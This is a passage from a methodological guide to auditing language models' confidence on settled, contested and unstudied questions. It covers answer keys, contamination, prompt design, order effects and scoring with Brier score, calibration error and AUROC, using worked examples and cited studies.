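| Settled | raises the level of HDL cholesterol in the blood | Evidence clearly favours the thesis |
| Settled | lowers the risk of breast cancer | Evidence clearly favours the antithesis |
| No-evidence | lowers the risk of ingrown toenails | Insufficient evidence, if a literature search finds no studies |

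The amount of alcohol is the same in every item. If the settled items were all about heavy drinking, a model could get them right by learning to answer confidently whenever the dose is large.

The toenail item also shows why the key should not require a probability of 50% whenever evidence is missing. Most habits have no effect on most ailments, so a model could reasonably give the thesis a probability of 5% without having seen any studies. The auditor should accept that probability and use the verdict to check whether the model recognises that the research is missing.

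### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test items or their answers appear in a model's training data. It usually makes a model look more knowledgeable, but in this kind of audit it can also make a model look more cautious. If a question often appears on lists of controversies in the training data, the model may learn to call it controversial without learning anything about the evidence.

Public datasets make this likely because they reuse each other's questions. DebateQA took some of its starting questions from ConflictingQA, and the no-consensus set takes 100 questions from the same source. AVeriTeC put its newest claims in the test set so that a model trained on older text could not have seen them. But those claims date from December 2021 at the latest, so this no longer works for current models.

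Gürdal and Torul looked for signs of memorisation by comparing a model's errors on propositions from just before and just after its training data ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by 0.21 points on the five-point scale, while Claude 3 Haiku's did not change significantly. A rise would be expected if a model had memorised old answers, but it could also occur because the model lacked the newer evidence, so this test cannot separate memorised answers from real knowledge.

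The best protection is to write new items and keep most of them private. An auditor can also alter a famous question so that the answer becomes clear. If a model answers that the evidence is mixed on whether one or two drinks a day protects the heart, the auditor can ask about 15 drinks a day. A model that still gives that answer is probably responding to the topic rather than the evidence.

### When an open question closes

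Answer keys go out of date. In early October 2026, an auditor could have written an item on the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver gets a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables, with three variables in each condition, and must decide whether any assignment of values satisfies them all. The hypothesis was that, for some constant *c* greater than zero, every method needs about 2^(*cn*) steps. Nobody had proved or disproved it, so the right entry in the key would have been "open".

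Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm solves the puzzle in a number of steps whose exponent is roughly *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*). The factor multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any constant *c*. Anthropic soon published its own refutation.

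An auditor who kept using the old key would now penalise the best-informed models. The auditor would mark a model down for overconfidence if it gave the hypothesis a probability of 1%, but would accept an answer that called it an open problem. Other answers in the key could also be outdated, because the refutation disproves a stronger version of the hypothesis and removes the support for many results that assumed the hypothesis. The key should therefore record which items depend on the same unproved assumption.

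Many items can go out of date at once. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes how OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in early October that solved 372 open problems in mathematics. One was the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Experts cannot reliably predict how long an item will last. Gasarch recalls thinking in January 2026 that the conjecture would take another 10 to 20 years to resolve (*AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, 2026).

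The as-of date on each item should therefore be the last day on which somebody checked its key. By 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), an item calling the Riemann hypothesis unproved would have been wrong, while one calling P versus NP unsolved would still have been right. (P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most theorists think the answer is no, so the problem is open without being balanced.)

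The auditor also needs to know when the model's training data ended. A model trained on text up to August 2026, with no web access, would have no information about the refutation in October, so marking "open" as a mistake would be unfair. If the evidence changed between the end of the training data and the test, the auditor should drop the item for a model without web access and grade a model that can search the web against the updated key.

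### One item from source to key

AVeriTeC includes the claim that face masks cause hypoxia (a shortage of oxygen in the body's tissues) and labels it as conflicting. According to Xu, the evidence attached to the claim is that masks do not cause hypoxia in healthy people, with a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods.

The claim passes the first check because the dispute is about facts, but its wording does not specify the wearer, the type of mask, the length of time or how low the oxygen level must fall. The evidence is against the claim if it means that masks usually cause hypoxia, but the evidence on lung patients may support it if it means that some mask could cause hypoxia in somebody. The two sets of evidence do not contradict each other, because they concern different people.

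The auditor can split the claim in two. The version for healthy people might read:

> Claim A: In healthy adults at rest, wearing a surgical mask for an hour usually lowers blood oxygen saturation below 90%.
>
> Claim B: In healthy adults at rest, wearing a surgical mask for an hour does not usually lower blood oxygen saturation below 90%.

The auditor then looks for studies that measured people's oxygen levels with and without a mask, and traces any reviews back to the original studies to avoid counting the same study twice. A second person reads the same evidence and fills in the key without seeing the auditor's answer. If the two disagree slightly about the probability, the key can accept a wider range. If they disagree about whether the question is settled, they should reword the item or drop it.

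For this item, the finished key might read:

This item is settled in favour of claim B, with an accepted probability of 0% to 5% for claim A, because measurements in healthy people do not show a drop of this size. The key is current as of 5 December 2026. Repeated, well-controlled measurements showing saturation below 90% in most healthy wearers would change it.

The version about lung patients needs its own search, because one qualification in a fact-check is not enough to support an answer key. The question should specify the disease, the N95 mask, the number of hours and the same 90% threshold. It becomes a balanced item if the auditor finds substantial studies on both sides, and a no-evidence item if there is almost no research. If the auditor finds only two small studies that disagree, the item is best left out.

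## Putting the questions to a model

Once the items and the answer key are ready, the auditor has to decide what to put in the prompt, how to measure the model's confidence, and what to vary between runs. Some of these choices can change the measured confidence by 20 percentage points or more, so the auditor should settle them before testing and use the same ones for every model.

### Who supplies the two cases

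The sample item about moderate drinking contains two claims and no evidence. A model answers it from what it learned in training, so a bad answer could mean that the model never learned the research or that it weighs the research badly. To tell these apart, the auditor can add a case supporting each claim to the prompt. The auditor can write the cases, take them from a search, or have the model generate them.

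An auditor who writes the cases can draw on the notes in the answer key and keep the two cases similar in length, detail and tone. But the model then gets only the auditor's summary, and any slant in the summary will look like a slant in the model.

Retrieved documents are closer to what a model with web search works from, but the two sides may be very unequal in strength. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) uses 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supports the right answer and one that contradicts it. For example, a page that warns of lung disease from vaping is paired with one that calls vaping "not something harmful at all". A model that sided with the first page would be right. The auditor needs a separate answer key for the documents, because they may support a different conclusion from the literature as a whole.

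The third option is to have the model argue with itself, as in SIEV, a three-stage test built by Abbasloo. First the model answers a question. This answer is the thesis. A second copy of the model must then attack it, even if it looks correct. Finally the first copy reads the attack and gives a new answer, the synthesis, which scores only if it matches the known answer.

Abbasloo ran SIEV on 21 models, using school maths problems and multiple-choice exam questions. Every model was less accurate after the exchange. On the maths problems, GPT-5-chat fell from 96% to 56%, and o3 from 97% to 94%. These results mostly measure how well a model withstands bad criticism. Nearly all the first answers were right, so criticism supporting a different answer was usually wrong, and the model did best to ignore it. On a balanced item, the criticism may be as strong as the original answer.

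In an audit, SIEV's combined score would also favour models that invent a case against settled claims. It multiplies the accuracy of the final answers by 0.7 + 0.3 × *OC*, where *OC* is the share of questions on which the attack reaches a different answer from the thesis. GPT-5-nano's final accuracy on the maths problems was 84.4%, but only 15.5% of its attacks reached a different answer, so it scored 84.4 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.155) = 63.0. Yet 95% of its first answers were right, so most of its attacks could have reached a different answer only by getting the problem wrong.

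The outcome also depends on which model writes the attack. GPT-5's final accuracy on the maths problems rose by 5 to 14 points when other models wrote it. So if each model writes its own cases, the auditor is testing the models on different material. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are overconfident in their own answers, so a model may also favour the case that resembles its first answer.

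*DARE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead asks a model for a separate confidence score for each side of a claim. DARE is a system for checking claims against a database of facts. In each round, it retrieves some facts, and a model argues for and against the claim and scores each side from 0 to 1. If the scores differ by at least 0.5, the model gives a verdict. Otherwise, the system retrieves more facts, for up to five rounds. One claim was that Aaron Boogaard came from Canada, where French is one of the languages. After the first round, DARE had confirmed only his birthplace, and the scores were 0.55 for and 0.45 against. After it found the entry on Canada's languages, the scores were 0.95 and 0.10.

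Arguing both sides seems to improve accuracy. On 9,041 claims with known answers, DARE was 88% accurate, and this fell to 63% when the model assessed each claim from one side only. Separate scores could also show why a model is unsure, since two scores of 0.9 would suggest strong evidence on both sides, while two scores of 0.1 would suggest hardly any. But DARE uses only the difference between the scores, which is zero in both cases, and after the fifth round it must answer "supported" or "refuted". Its prompt also puts the verdict before the scores, so the model can fit the scores to a verdict it has already given. An auditor who uses the two scores should keep both, label them as strength of evidence, and ask for a probability separately.

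For most audits, the bare claims are the best starting point, because people usually ask such questions without attaching evidence. If a model does badly on an item, the auditor can repeat it with written cases to find out whether the model lacked the knowledge or weighed it badly.

### Whether to offer "inconclusive" as an answer

A model cannot answer that the evidence is inconclusive if the prompt allows only "A" or "B". But models can choose an extra option for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models 1,000 true-or-false logic questions, first with those two options and then with "Unknown" as a third. Every question had a definite answer, yet the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. When the researchers offered "Triangular"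 or "Cerulean" instead of "Unknown", the models chose it almost as often, and one reply described "Cerulean" as a "placeholder for uncertainty".

Ling and colleagues conclude that models often abstain on questions they can answer, but some of the uncertainty was probably real. When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the questions the models had abstained on, the models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same. The models also chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the right answer.

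Giving a model the option to answer that there is insufficient information can remove more right answers than wrong ones. *MuSeToM* (2026) tested whether models can tell when a character in a story has changed their mind. Adding this option cut wrong reports of a change from 41.7% to 35.0%, but also cut correct reports from 76.7% to 59.2%.

Other models rarely choose such an option even when they should. In an experiment from *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), four models never chose "none of the above" when a problem had a solution. When there was no solution, three of them chose it 56% to 61% of the time, and the fourth, a Claude 4.5 model, did so 3% of the time.

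The auditor should therefore offer the inconclusive verdicts and measure how much offering them influences the model's answers. If every item has the same options, the settled items will show how often a model picks an inconclusive verdict without good reason. Identical options also avoid revealing which questions are contested.

### Neutral requests, pressure and explicit checks

Offering an inconclusive verdict is milder than inviting doubt. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) shows how much inviting doubt can change a model's response. Lavinda gave ChatGPT six versions of a student's chemistry results, one sound and five with a planted error, and held a three-turn conversation about each. The first turn was a neutral request to calculate the yield and evaluate the work. In the second, the user asked "Are you sure?" and mentioned that a teaching assistant had found something wrong,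 without saying what. In the third, the user asked for a line-by-line check for anything impossible or inconsistent.

ChatGPT caught three of the five errors after the neutral request and all five after the pressure, so there were none left for the explicit check. But in the later turns it also doubted the sound results, calling their melting point "almost too good", although it kept the correct yield throughout. Anyone who saw only the last turn would conclude that ChatGPT catches every error, but it missed two of them when nobody hinted at a problem.

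Noticing an error did not guarantee a correct answer either. In one version, 2.75 millilitres had become 2.75 litres. ChatGPT first used the wrong volume and calculated a yield of 51.2%. When pressed, it identified the mistake but kept its answer of 51.2%, although the correct yield was 55.5%. The equivalent in an audit would be a model conceding that the evidence is mixed but leaving its probability at 4%.

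Six conversations are too few to estimate how often any of this happens. Because the turns always came in the same order, nobody can tell whether the explicit check would have worked without the pressure before it. *Certainty robustness* (2026) describes a better design, in which three separate follow-ups start from the same first answer: "Are you sure?", "You are wrong!", and a request for a confidence rating from 1 to 100.

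An auditor can branch in the same way. The main score should come from the neutral request, because that is closest to an ordinary question. In one pressure branch, the user could say that a friend is certain that moderate drinking protects the heart, and in another, that the friend is certain it doesn't. Neither remark adds much evidence, so the model's probability should barely move. In a last branch, the auditor could ask for the strongest evidence on each side and whether it settles the question. If the model calls the evidence mixed only in this branch, it can identify the conflict when prompted but doesn't mention it otherwise.

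### Three ways to read confidence

The auditor can ask the model for a number, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or read the probabilities that the model computes for its next token (a word or part of a word).

Counting answers measures consistency, not the probability of a claim. A model that gives the thesis a 55% probability and always picks the likelier claim would choose the thesis 20 times out of 20. Consistent answers can also be wrong. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to two models and drew three extra answers to each. On six of the models' 17 combined errors, all the extra answers agreed with the error. The models' stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in about 95% of comparisons. The corresponding figures for agreement between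 samples were 77% and 79%.

Token probabilities depend heavily on the text that comes before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* measured this with five open-weight models and four sets of questions. Each model gave an answer and stated a probability for it. The researchers then held the answer, the stated probability and the mark for correctness fixed, and measured the answer's token probability in different contexts. It averaged 15% after the bare question and 73% after the full prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability.

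The change also affected which method looked better. With the bare question, token probability was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in 57% of comparisons, compared with 70% for stated confidence. With the full prompt, the figure for token probability rose to 76%, while the figure for stated confidence stayed at 70%.

Comparisons of calibration depended just as much on the prompt. The researchers used expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. After the bare question, the two methods' errors differed by 0.304 on average, and switching to the full prompt changed that difference by 0.287. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the better method became the worse one. Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess, so a study has to publish its whole prompt rather than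 only report whether it asked for confidence.

Stated confidence has problems too. When the researchers supplied an answer and asked only for its probability, the models' confidence was 11 points higher for the standard form of a right answer than for another accepted form. It was only 6 points higher for a right answer than for a plausible wrong one. Most of these models were small, and none reasoned before answering, so current frontier models may do better. Still, the auditor should word each claim identically for every model.

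The format of the number matters too. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) asked models for either one probability or five weighted estimates, and averaged the five. In all 15 set-ups, the averaged estimates were at the extremes less often than the single probabilities, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. An auditor who used the five-estimate format could make an overconfident model look cautious.

Despite these problems, the audit's main measure is the single number the model states, which is what a user would read. Repeated answers show how stable that number is. Token probabilities are an optional extra, and many companies don't make them available.

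### Swapping the order and adding up the answers

Models often favour a claim because of its position. When Han and colleagues reversed the order of the two web pages, 11% to 25% of answers changed, depending on the model. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models judged legal disputes, and reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared a research proposal with a flawed copy of it, and reversing the order often changed their reported confidence even when they judged the pair correctly in both orders.

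No standard correction would remove the order effect, so the auditor has to run both orders and compare the results. The open-weight judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) favoured the argument they read first, while earlier work on a different debate format had found a preference for the second speaker. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that the size of the effect varied at least fivefold within one model, Gemma 4, depending on the headings and the amount of repeated text. Most of the order effects in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) were small, but one for GPT-5 mini reached 23 points.

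Suppose a model gives these answers on the drinking item:

| Prompt | Claim | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims, thesis first | Thesis | 70% |
| Both claims, thesis second | Thesis | 45% |
| Antithesis on its own | Antithesis | 55% |

The order effect is 70 − 45 = 25 points, and the average for the thesis is 57.5%. An auditor who ran only one order would have seen either a clear lean towards the thesis (70%) or a slight lean away from it (45%), and both might have fallen within the range of a wide answer key.

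The third row allows a coherence check. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but 70% and 55% make 125%. Someone who trusted both numbers would pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the thesis is true, and 55 cents for a similar ticket on the antithesis. Only one ticket can pay out, so they would spend $1.25 to get $1 back. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use guaranteed losses like this one to measure incoherence. They also found that irrelevant details in a prompt can make the incoherence about ten times worse, which is a good reason to keep items short.

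The check is fair only if the two numbers come from similar prompts. The total would be exactly 100% with the 45% from the second row, but it is 112.5% with the average of the two orders. The cleanest method is to have the model also rate the thesis on its own in a separate conversation, because a model that gives both probabilities in one reply can make them add up by subtracting the first from 100.

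*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) ran this kind of check on 480 pairs of statements, one saying that a label applied to a text and the other that it did not. The probabilities stated by Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, should have added up to 100% for each pair. They missed by an average of 12 points, usually because the model accepted both statements too readily. Its token probabilities missed by 29 points in the opposite direction, and in 196 pairs they favoured "no" for both statements. A failed check may therefore reflect how the auditor reads the confidence as well as the model's judgement. Wording contributes too, because a model can misread a negation, so the auditor should use a plain "does not" and avoid double negatives.

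The best current models are more consistent, at least on related tests. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, checked whether a model's probability for a claim matched the one implied by its answers to related questions. GPT-6.1 Sol was off by an average of 0.08 in log odds and Claude Opus 5.5 by 0.12, which is about 2 and 3 percentage points for a probability near 50%. But a model can pass this check perfectly and still be badly overconfident, for example by giving the thesis 4% and the antithesis 96% when the evidence is inconclusive.

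### Fresh conversations and repeats

Each of these prompts needs a new conversation, with any memory feature switched off, because a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model that could see its own earlier answer was overconfident in it. Spreading information over several turns can also change a model's stated confidence. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) compared giving a model clues one at a time with giving it a summary of them in a single prompt. Accuracy hardly differed, but on one guessing game Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence was 87% with separate clues and 73% with the summary.

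The auditor also needs to repeat each prompt to separate an order effect from ordinary variation. Suppose a model's answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 10 points. With five runs in each order, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 10 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 6 points. A 25-point difference would stand out, but a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance. Five runs of each order and five of each claim on its own make 20 conversations per item, or 2,000 for an audit of 100 items.

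### A prompt template and a log

The main prompt could read:

> Claim A: [first claim]
>
> Claim B: [second claim]
>
> How likely is each claim to be true, from 0% to 100%?
>
> Which of these best describes the evidence?
>
> - It clearly favours claim A.
> - It clearly favours claim B.
> - There is substantial evidence on both sides, and it does not settle the matter.
> - There is too little evidence to tell.
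>
> Explain your answer in one or two sentences.

The auditor swaps the claims in half of the runs and shuffles the four verdicts. The prompt doesn't mention controversy, caution or testing, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested. For the coherence check, the auditor uses a shorter prompt to give the model one claim and ask only how likely it is to be true.

Lavinda's experience shows why the auditor should keep a full log. The free version of ChatGPT did not reveal which model was answering, and the surviving records contain the replies but not the exact messages sent, so nobody can repeat the test precisely. For each run, an auditor should record:

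| What to record | Details |
|---|---|
| Item | Item number, kind of item, and date of the answer key |
| Model | Exact version, system prompt, reasoning setting, temperature, and whether web search was on |
| Run | Order of the claims and verdicts, repeat number, date and time |
| Prompt | The full text, including any cases or retrieved documents |
| Reply | The full text, unedited |
| Result | Both probabilities, the verdict, and how the auditor extracted them |

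The log should include refusals and replies without a usable number. If a model refuses mainly on contested items, dropping those replies would leave only the questions it answered, and the audit would misstate how it handles the rest.

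## Scoring the answers

For each reply, the auditor now has a probability, a verdict and a short explanation. Researchers usually score probabilities with the Brier score, expected calibration error or AUROC, all of which require knowing which claims are true. Nobody knows that for a balanced item. Even when the answers are known, these measures can give different models the best score, so the auditor needs to understand what each one rewards.

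### The three measures

Let *p* be the probability that a model assigns to a thesis, and let *y* be 1 if the thesis is true and 0 if it is false.

The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all the items, and a lower score is better. It needs an outcome for every item, but it can score even a single answer.

Expected calibration error (ECE) needs many outcomes, because it compares the average probability in each group of answers with the share of theses that were true. Larger groups count for more:

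ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |average probability − share true|

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true thesis received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order matters, so a model that gave 51% to every true thesis and 50% to every false one would score 1.

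### Three imaginary models

Suppose half the items in an audit are settled and half are balanced, and the thesis is true in half of each group. Only an all-knowing scorer could tell which of the balanced items have a true thesis.

- Model A gives every thesis 50%.
- Model B always gives 90% to one of the two claims. It picks the true claim on settled items and picks at random on balanced ones.
- Model C gives 90% to the true claim on settled items and answers 50% on balanced ones.

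Model C does what the auditor wants. Model A hedges on everything, and model B is as confident about open questions as about settled ones.

Model A's Brier score is 0.5² = 0.25 on every item. Model B scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on each settled item. On balanced items it scores 0.01 when it is right and 0.9² = 0.81 when it is wrong, which averages 0.41. Its overall score is (0.01 + 0.41) / 2 = 0.21. Model C scores 0.01 on settled items and 0.25 on balanced ones, or 0.13 overall.

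ECE puts all of model A's answers in one group because the model gave every thesis 50%. Half the theses were true, so its error is zero. The theses to which model B gave 90% were always true on settled items and true half the time on balanced ones, or 75% of the time overall. That is a gap of 15 points, and the gap is the same for the theses to which it gave 10%, so its ECE is 0.15. Model C has a gap of 10 points on the settled half and none on the balanced half, so its ECE is 0.05.

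Model A's AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison is a tie. Model B gave 90% to three-quarters of the true theses and a quarter of the false ones. The true thesis therefore ranks higher in 3/4 × 3/4 = 56.25% of comparisons and ties in another 37.5%, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Model C never ranks a false thesis above a true one. The two tie only when both come from balanced items, which happens in a quarter of comparisons, so its AUROC is 1 − 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.875.

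| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, settled items | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Brier score, balanced items | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Brier score, all items | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ECE, all items | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| AUROC, all items | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

Model A ranks first on ECE with a perfect score, although its answers give a user no information. ECE also understates model B's errors. Model B is overconfident by 40 points on balanced items and underconfident by 10 on settled ones, and these errors partly cancel because its answers to both kinds of item fall into the same groups.

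The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how the Brier score combines calibration with discrimination:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, so a low value is good. Resolution measures how far the share of true theses in each group differs from the overall share. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is 0.25 when half the theses are true. Model A scores 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Model B has worse calibration, but its resolution outweighs that penalty, and it scores 0.0225 − 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.21. Model C scores 0.005 − 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.13.

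Real measurements can differ in resolution while their ECEs look the same. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with a behavioural measure based on consensus and a signal from inside the model. The researchers had predicted that the behavioural measure would have the lowest ECE and stated confidence the highest. All three fell between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to separate, but the behavioural measure had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. (The three measures covered somewhat different sets of questions, so the comparison is not exact.)

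### When flat confidence looks like good calibration

Real models have produced a result similar to model A's. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), five models answered questions about tables and stated their confidence in each answer. GPT-4o had the lowest ECE, 0.234, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.235. But GPT-4o's AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.522, so its confidence was almost useless for telling which answers to trust. Gemini's AUROC was 0.812.

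GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.234, the same as its ECE. A model that always gave 100% confidence and was right 76.6% of the time would get the same two scores, so GPT-4o's confidence was probably close to 100% on nearly every question. It looked best calibrated because it was right fairly often, not because it was less confident when it was wrong. Gemini had a better Brier score, at 0.182.

A developer can also reduce ECE without improving the model's judgement. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined 554 placement decisions by GPT-4.1, of which 53% were correct. The model's token probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%. Rescaling them lowered the average to 53%, matching the model's accuracy, and cut the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157. But the rescaled probabilities were no better at identifying the mistakes, as AUROC fell slightly from 0.644 to 0.623.

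Some tests directly penalise a model whose confidence hardly varies between answers. Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, asked eight models 12 factual questions each. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 100% confidence on 11 of them and 95% on the other, and the automatic scorer marked 8 of its answers correct. Oliveira's penalty lowered the model's score from 60 to 41 out of 100. The cut-offs for this penalty are hard to defend, since Oliveira chose them after seeing the results.

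Penalising a model for giving the same confidence every time would be wrong for balanced items, where answering 50% every time may be correct. The penalty is also unnecessary, because the settled items already reveal this behaviour.

### When the outcomes are known

Forecasting tests can use all three measures, because their questions eventually resolve. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduces KalshiBench, a forecasting test built from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people trade on future events. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, answered 300 yes-or-no questions that resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended.

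Claude Opus 4.5 gave "yes" a probability of at least 90% on 20 of the 300 questions, averaging 94.6%. Only 14 of the 20, or 70%, resolved "yes". This 24.6-point gap accounts for 20/300 × 0.246, or about 0.016, of the ECE of 0.120.

About 40% of the questions resolved "yes", so a forecaster who gave "yes" a 40% probability every time would have a Brier score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Claude did slightly better, with 0.227. The other four models scored between 0.339 and 0.433, so a user would have got better forecasts from the base rate than from any of them.

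The baseline varies between tests. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses 0.1875, the score from guessing among four options with 25% confidence every time. Five of the 15 models tested scored worse. A Brier score of 0.2 would therefore be better than the baseline on KalshiBench but worse than the one on ConfidenceBench.

The KalshiBench results also show how misreading a model's stated probabilities can distort its calibration score. The prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" and then for the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, yet it gave a probability of 50% or more on 299 of the 300 questions, so it was almost certainly reporting confidence in its own answer. Nel scored the numbers as probabilities of "yes" and so compared their average of 80% with the 40% of questions where the correct answer was "yes". That gap accounts for nearly all of the model's ECE of 0.395.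 It is fairer to compare the 80% with the model's accuracy of 65%, which suggests that it was overconfident by about 15 percentage points on average.

Other models seem to have made the same mistake less often. DeepSeek-V3.2 must have answered "no" while giving "yes" a probability of at least 50% on at least 161 questions, and Claude on at least 14. Claude's lead may partly reflect how well it followed the instructions. Nel also concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, but this depends heavily on GPT-5.2's score.

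An audit prompt that asks for a probability for each claim makes this confusion easier to spot. If a model gives claim A a probability of 80% and then writes that the evidence clearly favours claim B, the auditor should check what the number represents before scoring it.

### When nobody knows the answer

The Brier score can still guide the scoring of an unresolved item. Suppose that, given the evidence, the thesis has a probability *q* of being true. A model that answers *p* can expect a Brier score of:

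*q*(*p* − 1)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term is the same for every model. The rest is the squared distance between the model's probability and the one the evidence supports, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. For model B on a balanced item, the distance is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and 0.4² + 0.25 gives the 0.41 in the table.

The auditor can therefore measure how far each answer is from the answer key. Since the key accepts a range, the simplest rule is to score an answer inside the range as 0 and any other answer by its distance from the nearest end of the range. If the key for the drinking item accepted 18% to 75%, an answer of 40% would score 0, 4% would score 14, and 90% would score 15.

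This measures agreement with the auditor's reading of the evidence, not calibration. Suppose the key lists 50% for each of 100 theses, and decades later 80 of them turn out to be true. A model that gave each thesis 80% would be perfectly calibrated, but the audit would place it 30 points from the key. The three-model example avoided this problem only by assuming that each side of a balanced item is true half the time. A real auditor can't check that assumption, whether the key comes from experts, fact-checkers or the auditor's own reading.

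Settled items are a poor sample for measuring calibration, even though their answers are known, because the auditor chose them for being clear. Model C gave the true claim 90% on every settled item, and because it was right every time, it counts as underconfident. That is a minor fault compared with giving 90% to claims that the evidence leaves open.

Coherence checks, which need neither outcomes nor an answer key, can also compare claims of different strength. The claim that moderate drinking lowers the risk of heart disease by at least 20% cannot be more probable than the claim that it lowers the risk at all. If a model gives the stronger claim a probability of 45% in one conversation and the weaker claim 35% in another, at least one answer must be wrong.

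### Two error rates instead of one score

An overall score depends on the proportion of each kind of item the auditor includes. In the example, model B's Brier score is better than model A's, 0.21 to 0.25. If 80% of the items were balanced, model B would score 0.8 × 0.41 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.33, and model A would still score 0.25. Model A does better whenever more than 60% of the items are balanced.

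The auditor should report each kind of item separately. Models A and C tie at 0.25 on the balanced items, so reporting only those would not distinguish them.

Two error rates summarise the result:

- The directional commitment rate is the share of balanced items on which the model declares for one side.
- The false balance rate is the share of settled items on which the model treats the question as open.

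If the models' verdicts match their probabilities, model A has a commitment rate of 0% and a false balance rate of 100%. For model B, the figures are 100% and 0%. For model C, both are 0%.

The two rates have to be reported together, because a model can lower either one by changing how readily it commits. A model that commits on 30% of items regardless of the evidence has a commitment rate of 30% and a false balance rate of 70%. The rates add up to 100% for any model that commits equally often on both kinds of item, so a smaller total is evidence that the model tells them apart. Averaging the rates would hide the difference between models A and B, which would both get 50%.

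A model can also commit to the wrong side of a settled item, for example by denying that drinking raises the risk of breast cancer. The auditor should count these ordinary factual errors separately, because a model that confidently got every settled item wrong would have a false balance rate of zero. For no-evidence items, the auditor should report how often the model answered that there was too little evidence and how often it described a conflict that doesn't exist.

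The auditor also has to decide what counts as committing to a side. The plainest sign is a verdict that one side is clearly favoured. Another is a probability outside the accepted range. A reply can show one sign without the other, so counting them separately shows whether the problem is in the verdicts, the probabilities or both. If a model commits in 3 of its 10 runs on an item, the item should count as 0.3, because recording only the majority verdict would hide those three replies.

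### How many items are enough

If a model commits on 20 of 100 balanced items, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.078, or about 8 points either way

The commitment rate across similar questions could plausibly be from 12% to 28%. Halving this margin of error would take four times as many items. Even a perfect result leaves some doubt, because a model with a true commitment rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of committing on none of 100 items.

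Comparing two models works better when both answer the same questions. Suppose one commits on 20 of 100 items and another on 30. If they answered separate sets of questions, the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of about 12 points and could easily be due to chance. If they answered the same set and both committed on 15 of the items, then the first model alone committed on 5 and the second alone on 15. The margin shrinks to about 9 points, slightly less than the difference between the models.

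Repeated runs do not count as extra items. Twenty conversations about moderate drinking give a precise estimate of how a model handles that question, but little evidence of how it handles others. A model can also pass or fail items about the same topic together. An auditor who writes several items in each family should therefore estimate the margin of error with a form of bootstrapping that resamples whole families and recalculates the rate each time.

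ECE is especially unreliable on small sets, even when every answer is known. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 70% to ten claims, the chance that exactly seven are true is only about 27%. Any other result creates a gap that looks like miscalibration. Oliveira avoided ECE on a 24-question task for this reason.

### Counting hedges

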